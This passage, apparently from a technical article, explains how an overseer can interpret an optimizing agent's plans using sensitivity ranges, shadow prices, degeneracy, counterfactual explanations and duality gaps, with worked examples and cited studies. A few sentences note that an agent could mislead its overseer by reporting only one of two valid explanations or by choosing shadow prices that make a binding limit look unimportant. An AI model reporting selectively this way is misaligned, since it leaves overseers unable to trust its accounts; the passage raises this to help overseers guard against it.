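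Continuous time adds a difficulty because the boundaries between regions can be curved. *On Exact Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control Problems* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, shows how to compute these curves exactly. Previously, researchers had trained a classifier to tell such regions apart, which gave only an approximate map. The paper studies an evaporator whose controller has seven regions and eight boundaries, four of them curved.

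### When the map is too big to draw

The distillation column's controller tracks only two quantities and adjusts one setting. At each of ten steps, the setting can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conceivable patterns, but only 23 occur. Tøndel and Johansen (2002), in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, write that the number of regions increases dramatically as a system gains states, inputs and constraints. Jost and Mönnigmann consider explicit control useful only for small systems, because the storage it needs grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

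Varying even one number can produce too many pieces to examine individually. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1980 result by Katta Murty, who constructed linear programs in which sweeping a single parameter produces 2ⁿ pieces, which is over a billion for *n* = 30.

One solution is to compute only part of the map. Jost and Mönnigmann store information about some of the regions and use it to speed up a controller that otherwise solves its problem from scratch. An overseer who wants to explain one decision can compute just the region that contains it and perhaps the neighboring ones. Another solution is to approximate the map. *Decision-Focused Surrogate Modeling for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (2024) does this by fitting a simpler optimization model that gives nearly the same decisions.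 The overseer then has to check how closely the approximation matches the agent.

The simplest substitute is sampling, or solving the problem again for several values. Istace and colleagues warn that sampling can miss breaks or smooth them over. Someone who tried 0, 100 and 200 review hours and joined the scores with straight lines would estimate 1,167 points at 50 hours, but the true figure is 2,000.

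Shadow prices make sampling much more reliable. The score's graph is concave, so it never rises above the line that passes through a sampled point with the shadow price there as its slope. Solving at 20 hours gives 800 points and a shadow price of 40 points per hour. Solving at 100 hours gives 2,333 points and a shadow price of 6.67. The lines through these two points cross at 50 hours and 2,000 points. If the overseer solves the problem at 50 hours and finds a score of exactly 2,000, the three solutions together show that the score follows the two lines all the way from 20 to 100 hours.

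### Why the plan can jump

Suppose the value of A rises from 59 to 61 points per unit while B stays at 30. At 59, the agent does 40 units of A and 20 of B and earns 2,960 points. At 61, it does 50 units of A and none of B and earns 3,050. The switch comes at 60, where the two plans, and every mixture of them, earn 3,000 points. At any other value in this range, only one of the two is best. The agent therefore drops all 20 units of B at once, even though its best score rises continuously.

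Istace and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for linear programs in general. When the objective changes, the best score and the shadow prices move continuously, but the plan can jump. The shadow prices can also jump if a limit changes, even though the plan can move continuously. For example, the price of a review hour jumps from 40 to 6.67 at 50 hours.

The jumps disappear if we consider all plans that score within a small distance of the best, instead of only the best plan. With A worth 61 points, the 40-and-20 plan scores only 10 points below the best, so an agent that accepted anything within 10 points could keep it. Istace and colleagues consider such a tolerance realistic, since data and solvers are never exact. When an agent produces two very different plans for nearly identical problems, the overseer should compare the plans' scores before looking for a change in what the agent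 is pursuing, because a near tie would be enough to explain the difference.

Changes in how much of a resource each task uses are harder to analyze. They can make the best score itself jump, and a tolerance may not help. The plan can also change in an unexpected direction. If a unit of A took 1.5 review hours instead of 1, the agent would do more of A, 48 units instead of 40, and only 4 units of B. This is because review time would be scarcer and A would still earn more per review hour than B.

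### Stable plans that lose money

Higle and Wallace (2003) argue in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* that a plan based on rough data isn't safe to use just because sensitivity analysis shows that it hardly changes when the data change, though analysts often find this reassuring.

Their example is a furniture company that expects to sell up to 150 desks, 125 tables and 300 chairs. Desks and tables make a profit, while a chair costs $10.60 to make and sells for $10. The best plan is to make 150 desks, 125 tables and no chairs, for a profit of $4,165. Ranging makes this plan look very solid, because at any level of demand the company should make all the desks and tables it can sell, and no chairs. But if the company has to build the furniture before it knows the demand, and can then sell only 50 desks and 20 tables, it will have spent $9,835 to earn $3,800, a loss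 of $6,035.

Higle and Wallace give this low demand a probability of 30%, middling demand 40%, and high demand 30%. With those probabilities, the plan would earn $865 on average. The best plan in a model that accounts for the timing is to make 50 desks and 110 tables, which would earn $1,142. If the company must buy its wood and labor in advance but can decide later what to build, it can expect to earn $1,730, and it should make 200 chairs when demand is low. By then it has already paid for the materials, so selling chairs at $10 recovers some of the cost. The ranges computed from the original model would not have shown that making chairs could be worthwhile for this reason, because in that model the company knows the demand before it does anything.

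The trouble arises because demand is a limit. While a limit stays within its range, the same products stay in the plan, but their quantities can change, and the company has to commit to quantities. Uncertainty about points causes less trouble. If the agent in the two-task problem had to choose a plan before learning what A was worth, the plan with the highest expected score would be the best plan for A's average value, because the score is linear in that value.

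Higle and Wallace accept sensitivity analysis where all the uncertainty will be gone before anyone decides. An overseer explaining a choice after the fact is in a similar position, since the agent planned with particular numbers and the overseer wants to know how the plan depended on them. Ranges answer that well, but they don't justify the choice. In the furniture company's case, they correctly explain that the model calls for no chairs because each one would lose 60 cents at any level of demand. The overseer would need a different model to judge whether it was wise to build 150 desks before knowing how many would sell, because that question is about the original model's assumptions.

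## Why this plan and not the one the overseer expected?

The ranges in the previous section show what would change the agent's plan. A surprised overseer usually has a different plan in mind and wants to know why the agent didn't choose it. One way to explain this is to force the expected feature into the solution, solve the problem again and see how much worse the result is. Another is to find the smallest change to the problem that would have made the expected plan the best one. For a single task that the agent left out, such as task C, the reduced cost gives both answers.

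### Forcing the expected feature into the plan

Suppose the overseer expected at least 30 units of task B. Adding the constraint *b* ≥ 30 and solving again gives 20 units of A and 30 of B, worth 1,700 points instead of 2,200. The ten extra units of B add 300 points but take 20 review hours, which the agent can free only by giving up 20 units of A, worth 800 points.

The explanation depends on which alternative the overseer has in mind. "Why only 20 units of B?" could mean "rather than 30", which would lose 500 points, or "rather than the same number as A", which would lose about 333. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* makes this point with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything.

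The paper turns the idea into a four-step procedure and illustrates it with a small warehouse. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets among six shelves arranged in a ring. In the best plan, which takes about 20 time units, Jerry carries a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 via shelves 4 and 5.

1. The user asks why Jerry goes from shelf 4 to shelf 5.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, that the plan must not contain this move.
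3. It adds the constraint to the planning model, which produces a hypothetical model.
4. The same planner solves the hypothetical model, and the user compares the new plan and its cost with the original.

Without the move, Jerry would have to carry the pallet the other way around the ring, which takes 16 time units instead of 9. But the planner might instead give the pallet to Tom. Someone who edited only Jerry's route by hand would miss that possibility, so the planner has to solve the whole problem again.

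Most questions are easy to turn into constraints. Of the 168 questions in the paper's user study, 75 asked why the plan included some action, 35 why it used one action rather than another at a certain point, and 17 why it left an action out. Others were about timing and order. Users can add one constraint after another until they accept a plan or understand why their alternative is worse. They have to use the planner's names for actions and objects, but they don't have to share its costs or goals. The steps also apply to hybrid systems, the subject of *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, where quantities such as a battery's charge change continuously between discrete actions. A user could, for example, require the charge to stay above a certain level throughout the plan.

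The comparison depends on the quality of both solutions. If the plan forced to meet the user's requirement scores the same on the objective as the original, the objective doesn't explain the choice between them. If it scores better, the original wasn't optimal, which can easily happen because many planners stop at the first good plan they find. If neither plan is provably optimal for its version of the problem, part of the difference in score may come from the search rather than the requirement.

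### When the expected plan is impossible

If the overseer had asked for 30 units of each task, the solver would have found no feasible plan. A minimal conflicting set explains why. Its constraints cannot all hold together, but they could if any one were dropped. Here the set is *a* ≥ 30, *b* ≥ 30 and the limit of 80 review hours. The overseer can check the conflict by adding the first requirement to twice the second, which shows that the plan would need 90 review hours. The GPU limit isn't in the set because the plan would need only 90 of the 100 GPU-hours.

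A simple way to find such a set is to remove the constraints one at a time, putting each one back only if the rest no longer conflict. The constraints left at the end form a minimal conflicting set.

The overseer's request may conflict with more than one limit. A plan with 45 units of A and 30 of B would need 120 GPU-hours and 105 review hours, so it conflicts with each limit separately. An agent that reported only the shortage of GPU-hours would be correct, but buying 20 more GPU-hours wouldn't make the plan possible. The overseer has to repair one conflict and then check for others.

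### Three kinds of counterfactual explanation

*Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) defines three kinds of smallest change, or counterfactual explanation. For all three, someone must first specify which parameters may change, which plans count as the expected ones, and how to measure the size of a change.

A **weak** counterfactual makes at least one expected plan optimal. Suppose the overseer expected the agent to do only task A, and only the value of B may change. If B's value falls from 30 to 20 points per unit, the plan with 40 units of A and 20 of B scores 2,000 points, the same as 50 units of A, so the agent might still choose the mixed plan.

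A **strong** counterfactual makes every optimal plan an expected one, so the agent must choose an expected plan. Here, B's value would have to fall below 20. Lowering it to 19.9 works, but lowering it to 19.99 also works and is a smaller change. There is no smallest strong counterfactual, because for any value below 20, a value closer to 20 would also work.

A **relative** counterfactual makes an expected plan good enough, which usually means scoring at least as high as the original optimum or some fraction of it. If A's value rose from 40 to 44 points, doing only A would earn 2,200, matching the original optimum. The agent still wouldn't choose it, because the 40-and-20 plan would then earn 2,360. If the overseer accepted a score 10% below the original, no change would be needed, since 50 units of A already earn 2,000.

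These differences matter to someone who intends to act on the explanation. Kurtz and den Hertog's field includes planning food aid for the World Food Programme. A supplier may want to know what price would get her products into the food basket. In a small version of this problem, the cheapest basket is 1,750 grams of wheat from one supplier. Kurtz and colleagues ask how a second supplier could change her prices to sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice.

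The relative counterfactual cuts her wheat price from 500 to 29.1. A basket with her beans and rice would then cost no more than the original one, but the cheapest basket would contain only her wheat. The weak counterfactual cuts her bean price from 1,434 to 150 and her rice price from 1,336 to 75. A basket with her beans and rice then only ties for the cheapest, and the solver still bought all the wheat from her rival. The researchers found no strong counterfactual within two hours. A supplier who followed either explanation could cut her prices drastically and still sell no beans or rice.

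### Why the relative kind is easy to compute

Looking for a counterfactual means treating some of the problem's data as unknown. If *p* is the unknown value of a unit of A, the condition that the expected plan earn at least 2,200 points is

*p* × *a* + 30*b* ≥ 2,200.

This condition multiplies two unknowns, which usually makes a problem hard to solve. Kurtz and colleagues avoid this by replacing the product with a single unknown, *W* = *p* × *a*, the total points from task A. The condition becomes *W* + 30*b* ≥ 2,200, which is linear. If *p* must lie between 0 and 60, then *W* must lie between 0 and 60*a*, which is also linear. For the plan with 50 units of A and no B, the smallest possible *W* is 2,200, and dividing it by 50 gives back the value of 44 points.

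The same substitution works for resources, with total hours replacing the product of hours per unit and number of units. The set of possibilities is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two is also possible, but this is hard to see in the original unknowns. The method requires that quantities not be negative and that the data for each task can vary independently of the data for the others.

To keep the whole problem linear, the researchers also multiply the change in each task's data by the number of units of that task in the expected plan. A change to a task that the plan barely uses therefore counts for almost nothing, but an overseer may not agree that it is small.

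Weak and strong counterfactuals must also make a plan optimal, so the shadow prices that certify the plan are unknown too, and the substitution can't remove every product. The data that meet these conditions may even form separate regions. In one of the paper's examples, the feasible plans form a diamond and the expected ones lie in a vertical strip through its middle. Objectives that point steeply up or down make the top or bottom corner optimal, but a mixture of the two can make the right-hand corner optimal, which is outside the strip.

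The difference affects running times. On a fuller version of the diet problem, relative counterfactuals for price changes took at most 0.2 seconds to compute, and weak ones took up to a minute. When suppliers could also change the nutrients in their products, the search for weak counterfactuals always reached the one-hour limit. Kurtz and colleagues also computed relative counterfactuals for NETLIB, a standard collection of linear programs with up to 22,275 variables. For the group with the most variables and constraints, when ten columns of data could change, the linear version took about 5 seconds on average and the version with products took 203. Solving the original problems took 17 seconds.

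For most linear programs, then, finding the relative kind takes about as much computation as solving the problem once more. Forcing the expected feature into the plan also takes little computation, and Kurtz and colleagues recommend doing both.

### Yes-or-no decisions

When decisions must be whole numbers, even checking a proposed counterfactual is hard. The checker has to solve the changed problem twice, once as it is and once with the expected feature forced in. If the two solutions have equal scores, the change is a weak counterfactual.

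In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether any counterfactual exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one constraint may change. This puts the problem one level of difficulty above integer programming. As far as anyone knows, a machine that could solve any integer program in one step would still need a search that grows exponentially.

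Exact methods were tested on 960 cases of choosing the cheapest set of items whose weights reach a required total. Each case had 10 to 40 items, and each weight could change by up to 5%. The methods found a smallest change in 668 cases, reported that none existed in 250, and ran out of time after ten hours in the other 42. A hospital roster is a much larger problem than any of these cases.

Larger problems can be manageable if only a small part of the problem is allowed to change. The same researchers took 44 route-planning problems with 45 to 262 locations and asked what change to a single resource constraint would remove a given stop from the best route. They found an answer for 22 of them, in 15 seconds on average.

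For other cases, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, give up the guarantee of a smallest change. Their method tries many random changes to the data and checks which ones are counterfactuals. It uses the results to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts whether a change will be a counterfactual. Each question is whether a particular plan would still be feasible after the change. The researchers chose these questions because they had proved that, when only the constraints may change, the nearest counterfactual lies where some plan is about to become feasible or infeasible. The method then finds the closest promising change in each branch of the tree, checks it, and tries to move it closer to the original data.

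On 125 of the item-selection cases, the new method cut the median time from 989 seconds to 21, and its median change was less than 3% larger than the exact method's. The comparison is slightly uneven because the new method could use fractional weights. The new method also found a counterfactual for 82 of 100 questions about which of up to 50 sites to open to serve 50 customers, though the researchers knew of no exact method to compare it with on these problems. But it missed 13 of the item-selection cases in which the exact method had found a counterfactual, so an overseer can't take its failure to find one as proof that none exists.

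### A cheap generator that runs at half power

Great Britain's electricity system operator sometimes passes over a cheaper generator for a more expensive one, which has led to calls for more transparency. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, explain such decisions by finding the smallest change in electricity demand that would have reversed them.

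In the smallest example, five generators supply a network with five locations. The cheapest one, at $10 per megawatt-hour, produces only 234 of its possible 500 megawatts. Someone asks why it doesn't produce at least 400. The answer is that it would if demand at one location were 190 megawatts instead of 140.

That extra demand relieves one of the four congested lines, but not the one with the highest shadow price. The two results are consistent because the shadow price shows where more line capacity would save the most money, while the counterfactual shows which change in demand would let this generator run. An overseer who attributed the generator's low output to the line with the highest shadow price would have been wrong.

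A second example is a schedule of which generators to switch on over a day. A cheaper unit stayed off during the morning peak while a more expensive one ran. If demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 megawatts lower, the cheaper unit would have run, because demand would have risen slowly enough for that unit to keep up. This small change would have altered the schedule from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m.

Fritz and Bukhsh tested 200 questions on each of several networks, with a limit of ten minutes per question. On the largest network, with 300 locations, they could answer none of the questions about generator output using standard exact methods. They then checked which constraints had always or never been binding in 5,000 earlier solutions, and assumed that this would continue. With that shortcut, they answered all 200 questions, in 6.6 seconds on average. For switching decisions on the same network, they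 answered 162 questions with an exact method and 183 with the shortcut version. Although switching decisions are yes-or-no, the questions about them allowed only 24 hourly totals to change, whereas the questions about output allowed demand to change at every location.

The shortcuts can reduce accuracy. On a network with 30 locations, the changes found by the fast method averaged 21% of peak demand, compared with 6% for an exact method. Fritz and Bukhsh suspect that the fast method's caps on the dual variables were too tight. A method that assumes the same constraints will bind as in past cases is also likely to fail on a case unlike any of them, which may be the case the overseer most wants explained.

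### Which change is the smallest?

Each row of this table gives one change that, on its own, would make doing only task A optimal in the two-task problem.

| What changes | From | To | Size of change | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for B | 30 | 20 | 33% | 50 A (tied) |
| Points for A | 40 | 60 | 50% | 50 A (tied) |
| Review hours | 80 | 50 | 37.5% | 50 A |
| GPU-hours | 100 | 160 | 60% | 80 A |
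| GPU-hours per unit of A | 2 | 1⅓ | 33% | 75 A (tied) |
| GPU-hours per unit of B | 1 | 1½ | 50% | 50 A (tied) |

If any parameter may change and we measure the size of each change as a percentage, two of these changes are equally small. One suggests that the agent does some B because B is worth so much, and the other suggests that it does so because A uses so much computing time. Both explanations are correct, so an agent could deliberately draw attention away from one by reporting only the other.

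Even if only the two point values may change, which change counts as smallest depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the changes in points, the smallest change lowers B by 10 and leaves A alone. With straight-line distance, it sets A to 44 points and B to 22. If distance is the largest percentage change, it sets A to 48 and B to 24, the worst case that the tolerance approach found in the previous section.

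Engelhardt and colleagues give an example with ten items in which the chosen three exceed the required weight by 43. Reducing their combined weight by 44 leaves the selection one short, and there are many ways to divide the 44 among them. Different items take their place depending on the division, so changes of the same size explain the absence of four different items.

The overseer should therefore choose the parameters and the distance before seeing the answer, and ask for several of the smallest changes. Allowing only changes that could really happen also helps. Fritz and Bukhsh let demand vary because it differs from day to day, and Kurtz and colleagues suggest letting each supplier say which of her own prices and products she could change.

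### The model and the world

A counterfactual explanation describes what the model would have chosen. It also describes what would have happened in the world only if the model is right and everything it holds fixed would have stayed fixed. In the fuller diet problem, two suppliers who charge the same prices as each other are both advised to cut the price of beans from 800 to 255.4 and the price of wheat from 300 to 227.6. Each answer holds the other supplier's prices fixed. If both made these cuts, the buyer could meet the requirement from either supplier, and the other might sell nothing.

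The model may also be wrong about the agent. For example, the agent might have a hidden penalty of 5 points per review hour that is too small to change its plan. Under the stated model, the agent would switch to doing only A if B's value fell below 20 points, but with the penalty it would switch below 27.5. An overseer who set B's value to 25 and reran the agent would get 50 units of A instead of the 40 of A and 20 of B that the stated model predicts.

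## When do shadow prices mislead, and when do they not exist?

The two-task problem has exactly one set of shadow prices. Other problems have several sets that give different values for an hour. When decisions are yes or no, there may be no prices that prove the plan is the best one.

### One limit too many

Suppose the overseer adds a rule that the agent may do at most 60 units of work in all, so that *a* + *b* ≤ 60. The best plan has 40 units of A and 20 of B, so it just meets the new limit. The plan and its 2,200 points stay the same, but the prices are no longer fixed. If *w* is the price of room for one more unit of work, both tasks break even when

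2*y* + *z* + *w* = 40 (task A)

*y* + 2*z* + *w* = 30 (task B)

These two equations have three unknowns. The review-hour price *z* can be anything from 0 to 6.67, as long as *y* = 10 + *z* and *w* = 20 − 3*z*. The agent's supplies are worth 2,200 points under every such set of prices, so each set is a valid optimality certificate.

| Limit | Possible prices | Gain from one more | Loss from one fewer |
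|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 10 to 16.67 | 10 | 16.67 |
| Review hours | 0 to 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Units of work | 0 to 20 | 0 | 20 |

An extra review hour was worth 6.67 points because it let the agent swap some A for a larger amount of B, but the cap now prevents that swap. If the agent loses a review hour, it makes the opposite swap, which the cap allows, so the old shadow price of 6.67 still applies.

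This is degeneracy, where more constraints meet at the plan than are needed to determine it. Aucamp and Steinberg (1979), in *On the Nonquivalence of Shadow Prices and Dual Variables*, showed that dual variables then need not be shadow prices. An accurate report therefore gives two prices for each limit. Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, calls them the buying price, for one more unit, and the selling price, for one fewer. In a problem like this one, the buying price is the dual variable's lowest value across all the optimal sets of dual values, and the selling price is its highest.

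Buying prices can't simply be added together. An extra review hour alone is worth nothing, and so is room for an extra unit of work, but together they are worth 6.67 points because the agent can then make the swap. *Strong duality and sensitivity analysis in semi-infinite linear programming* (Basu, Martin and Ryan, 2018) describes the general rule. For any small enough change to the limits of a linear program, some optimal set of prices gives the exact effect, but different changes may need different sets. With infinitely many constraints, such as a limit that applies at every moment, there may be no such set.

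Degeneracy also makes it harder to say which limit explains the plan. If the overseer removes only the review limit or only the cap, the agent keeps its plan because of the other. If both were removed, it would do 100 units of B and earn 3,000 points. Someone who removed the limits one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither made any difference.

### What the software prints

Solvers usually print a single set of shadow prices. For the capped problem, the simplex method ends with one of two sets, depending on the sequence of pivots it follows.

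| | GPU-hour | Review hour | Unit of work | Printed range for review hours | Printed range for A's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One printout | 16.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 50 to 80 | 15 to 60 |
| The other | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 and up | 30 to 60 |

An overseer who relies on the first printout might pay for extra review hours that add no points. With the second, the overseer might cut review hours, expecting to lose nothing, and lose 6.67 points for each hour cut.

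The range printed with each price partly shows when that price is reliable. Ho proves that if the range leaves room for an increase, the printed price is the true buying price, and if it leaves room for a decrease, it is the true selling price. The first printout therefore gives the correct price for cuts, and the second gives the correct price for increases. To find the missing price, the overseer can change the limit slightly and solve again, or look for the lowest or highest price among all the sets of prices that make the supplies' total value equal the best score. In Ho's own example, the cheapest plan costs 254, and the LINDO solver printed a price of zero for one of the requirements. Raising that requirement by 0.1 increased the cost by 1.8, or 18 per unit.

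The last column shows a different error. The plan stays best until A's value falls to 15 points, but the second printout gives 30 as the lower limit. The solver represents the plan by a basis, a set of just enough binding constraints to determine it, and the printed range covers only the values for which that basis stays optimal. At 25 points for A, the solver would need a different basis for the same plan. Koltai and Terlaky (2000), in *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results*, found that most commercial packages reported sensitivity results for the basis rather than for the values of the decisions, and warned that misreading the output could cause considerable financial losses.

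*Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* (Dimény and Koltai, 2020) explains the three kinds of sensitivity range that Koltai and Terlaky distinguished. The same basis stays optimal within the first, the same activities stay in the plan within the second, and the best score changes at a constant rate within the third. The three ranges coincide when there is no degeneracy. When they differ, managers mostly need the third, but most solvers supply the first.

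Finding better ranges requires solving extra linear programs. Borgwardt, Happach and Zirkelbach (2020), in *An Algorithm for the Separation-Preserving Transition of Clusterings*, use one that finds how far the objective can move while some set of prices still proves the plan optimal. For A's points, this program would give 15 whichever basis the solver had reached. Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, had already reviewed the problems with standard software. They also tried more complete analyses on a large oil refinery model and found them workable.

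The problem persists in current software. Fellahi gave a benchmark with 27 constraints and 32 variables to three widely used solvers (HiGHS, Gurobi and CPLEX). All three found the same best value, −464.7531, but they disagreed about the prices. For one constraint, HiGHS and Gurobi gave a dual variable of −2.27 and CPLEX gave zero. For another, Gurobi gave −2.09 and the other two gave zero. None of the solvers had made a mistake. When a user on Gurobi's support forum reported different prices for the same model, a reply also attributed the difference to degeneracy.

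Two overseers could thus get different explanations of the same plan. An agent could make a limit look unimportant by picking a set of prices in which that limit's price is zero, and the certificate would still pass every check. An overseer can prevent this by asking for the lowest and highest possible price of each limit, which requires solving up to two more linear programs per limit.

Even a unique shadow price can be nearly useless if it holds only over a short range. If the cap were 60.1 units instead of 60, a review hour would have a unique price of 6.67, but only for the next 0.3 hours, so a whole extra hour would add only 2 points. Dimény and Koltai give three small problems in which the same limit is 14.5 and has a price of 1.04 that holds up to 15. Beyond 15, the price falls to 1.00 in one problem and to 0.43 in another, and the third has no feasible plan.

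### Projects that can't be split

Now suppose an agent has 10 hours and two projects, each of which it must do completely or not at all. Project P earns 10 points and takes 6 hours. Project Q earns 6 points and takes 5 hours. Doing both would take 11 hours, so the agent does only P.

The usual way to get shadow prices for such a problem is to relax it by allowing fractions. The agent then does all of P and spends the remaining 4 hours on four-fifths of Q, for 14.8 points. One more hour would let it do the last fifth of Q, so the shadow price of an hour is 1.2 points.

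| Hours | Best plan | Points | Points if fractions were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | P | 10 | 13.6 |
| 10 | P | 10 | 14.8 |
| 11 | P and Q | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | P and Q | 16 | 16 |

For the real agent, one more hour adds 6 points and one fewer does not lower its score, so the shadow price of 1.2 is too low for an added hour and too high for a removed one.

The prices also fail to prove that P alone is the best plan. If an hour costs *λ* points, P is worth 10 − 6*λ* after paying for its hours and Q is worth 6 − 5*λ*. Counting only the projects worth doing, the cap on every plan's score is

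10*λ* + max(0, 10 − 6*λ*) + max(0, 6 − 5*λ*).

The cap is lowest at *λ* = 1.2, where it equals 12 + 2.8 + 0 = 14.8. The best score is 10, so the duality gap is 4.8 points. The gap equals the value of the plan's 4 idle hours at 1.2 points each. In a linear program, complementary slackness would require the price of an hour to be zero when hours are left idle.

Charging for hours cannot replace the limit here. At any charge below 1.2 points, the agent would do both projects and use 11 hours, and at any charge between 1.2 and 1.67, it would do only P and use 6. At exactly 1.2, it would be indifferent between the two, but it isn't allowed to do both. (Not every nonconvex problem has a duality gap, and an important exception arises in reinforcement learning.)

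Idle hours can also mislead an overseer into thinking that time is not the obstacle. The plan leaves 4 hours unused, but the agent would do Q if it had one more. In a larger example from Fellahi, a factory assigns five tasks to three production lines at the lowest cost. The best assignment costs 43 and leaves 3 units of capacity unused on line A. One more unit on line A would still lower the cost to 41, because two tasks would then fit on it. In the relaxed problem, the saving is only 0.5. Line C's capacity also has a price of zero in the relaxed problem, although losing one unit there would make the job impossible.

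Fellahi also requested shadow prices from several programs for a problem with whole-number decisions. The solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP raised an error, and two modeling tools returned an empty value. HiGHS returned 0 without a warning. An overseer could easily take that 0 to mean that the limit doesn't matter, and in the case of P and Q would then miss a gain of 6 points.

### Prices at a local optimum

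Some problems are smooth but not convex, for example when an agent gets better at a task the longer it works on it. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between tasks D and E. Working *u* hours on D earns *u*² points, and working *v* hours on E earns 0.8*v*² points. Spending all 10 hours on D earns 100 points, and spending them all on E earns 80.

An agent that improves its plan in small steps can stop at the plan that spends all 10 hours on E, because every small change would lower its score. Moving one hour from E to D, for example, would lower it from 80 to 65.8. The KKT conditions hold at the all-E plan with a price of 16 points per hour, and at the best plan with a price of 20. They also hold at the worst way of using all 10 hours, which spends 4.44 hours on D and 5.56 on E and earns 44.4 points.

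The price of 16 is correct for small changes to the agent's plan. If the agent stays with E, another tenth of an hour adds about 1.6 points. But the price doesn't reflect the 20 points the agent is missing. In a convex problem, the same four conditions would have proved that the plan was the best. Before relying on the prices, the overseer therefore needs to know whether the solver proved that its plan was the best overall or only stopped where small changes no longer helped.

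Multipliers may also fail to exist. Suppose an agent maximizes a setting *x* subject to the rule *x*² ≤ 0. Its only choice is *x* = 0. Raising the limit to 0.01 would allow *x* = 0.1, a gain of 10 per unit of the limit. Raising it to 0.0001 would allow *x* = 0.01, a gain of 100 per unit. The rate grows without bound as the change shrinks, so no finite price exists. If the overseer had written the rule as *x* ≤ 0, the agent would have made the same choice, and the price would have been 1.

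Regularity conditions rule out such cases. A common one requires the slopes of the binding constraints to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. This condition guarantees exactly one set of multipliers at a local optimum. The rule on *x*² fails it because its slope at zero is zero. The capped two-task problem also fails it, because three constraints meet at one point in a plane. That problem still has at least one set of prices, as does every linear program with a best plan.

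### What the envelope theorem rescues

One kind of sensitivity analysis needs no convexity at all. Let *f*(*x*, *t*) be the score of plan *x* when some number in the objective has the value *t*, and let *V*(*t*) be the best score over a set of plans that doesn't depend on *t*. If *x*\* is a best plan at *t*, the envelope formula says that

*V*′(*t*) = ∂*f*(*x*\*, *t*)/∂*t*.

The best score *V* changes at the same rate as the score of the current plan, so one can ignore any change of plan when calculating that rate. Textbook versions assume a convex set of plans or similar structure. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, prove that the formula holds for any set of plans, wherever *V* has a slope.

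As *t* varies, the score of the fixed plan *x*\* never exceeds the best score, and the two are equal at the current value of *t*. The two curves touch there without crossing, so if both have a slope at that point, the slopes are equal.

This makes prices usable again for anything in the objective. If P is worth *p* points, the best score with 10 hours is *p* or 6, whichever is larger. At *p* = 10, the agent does P, so each extra point of P's value adds one point to the best score, even though the decision is yes or no. At *p* = 6, the agent is indifferent between P and Q, and the best score has a kink with no single slope. Sah and Zhao (1990) had earlier developed versions for choices the standard theorem did not cover, such as the number of projects, in *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*.

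The theorem doesn't apply to the shadow price of a limit, because changing the number of hours changes which plans are allowed. As a function of hours, the best score for P and Q is flat almost everywhere and jumps at 5, 6 and 11 hours. Its slope at 10 hours is zero, which is correct but gives no sign of the jump at 11. If the overseer charged for hours instead of limiting them, the charge would be part of the objective and the theorem would apply. At a charge of 1 point per hour, the agent would do both projects, and raising the charge by 0.01 would lower its score by 0.11 points.

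The theorem allows any set of plans, so it also covers an agent that considers only some of the possible plans, as long as it picks the best of those and considers the same ones when *t* changes. This makes the formula useful for imperfect agents, but an agent can satisfy it without having found the best plan overall. *The Converse Envelope Theorem* (Sinander, 2022) proves that the formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, the kind of condition that the agent stuck on task E also met.

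### Removing a limit and solving again

The most direct substitute for a missing shadow price is to remove the limit, solve the problem again and compare the scores. Without the limit on hours, the agent would do both P and Q and score 6 points more. Fellahi recommends this method for yes-or-no decisions and finds that removing line A's capacity limit lowers the factory's cost from 43 to 41.

The result is the value of removing the whole limit, which may be very different from the value of one more unit. The two values are equal in these two examples because a single extra unit is enough to reach the better plan. Removing limits one at a time can also miss limits that overlap, as it did with the review limit and the cap.

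Every limit requires a new solution, and earlier work may not help much. For linear programs with 200 constraints and 160 variables, Fellahi's software cut the time HiGHS needed per what-if question from 16.1 milliseconds to 1.7 by keeping the model and the solver session in memory. For smaller problems with whole-number decisions, with only 16 constraints and 12 variables, the same method cut the time from 86.9 milliseconds to 86.2. The solver spent nearly all the time searching for the best combination of decisions, and it had to repeat that search for each question.

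### Prices that round down

Another substitute for the price per hour is a price function, which gives a value for any amount of a resource and need not be a straight line. Deza, Badilla and Dey (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees*, credit the theory of such functions to Laurence Wolsey.

To derive a price function for projects P and Q, let *P* and *Q* each be 1 if the agent does that project and 0 if not, and let *h* be the number of hours.

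1. The limit on hours is 6*P* + 5*Q* ≤ *h*, and *Q* is at most 1. Adding the two gives 6*P* + 6*Q* ≤ *h* + 1.
2. Dividing by 6 gives *P* + *Q* ≤ (*h* + 1)/6. The left side is a whole number, so the right side can be rounded down.
3. Multiplying by 6 again and adding 4*P* ≤ 4 gives

10*P* + 6*Q* ≤ 4 + 6 × ⌊(*h* + 1)/6⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

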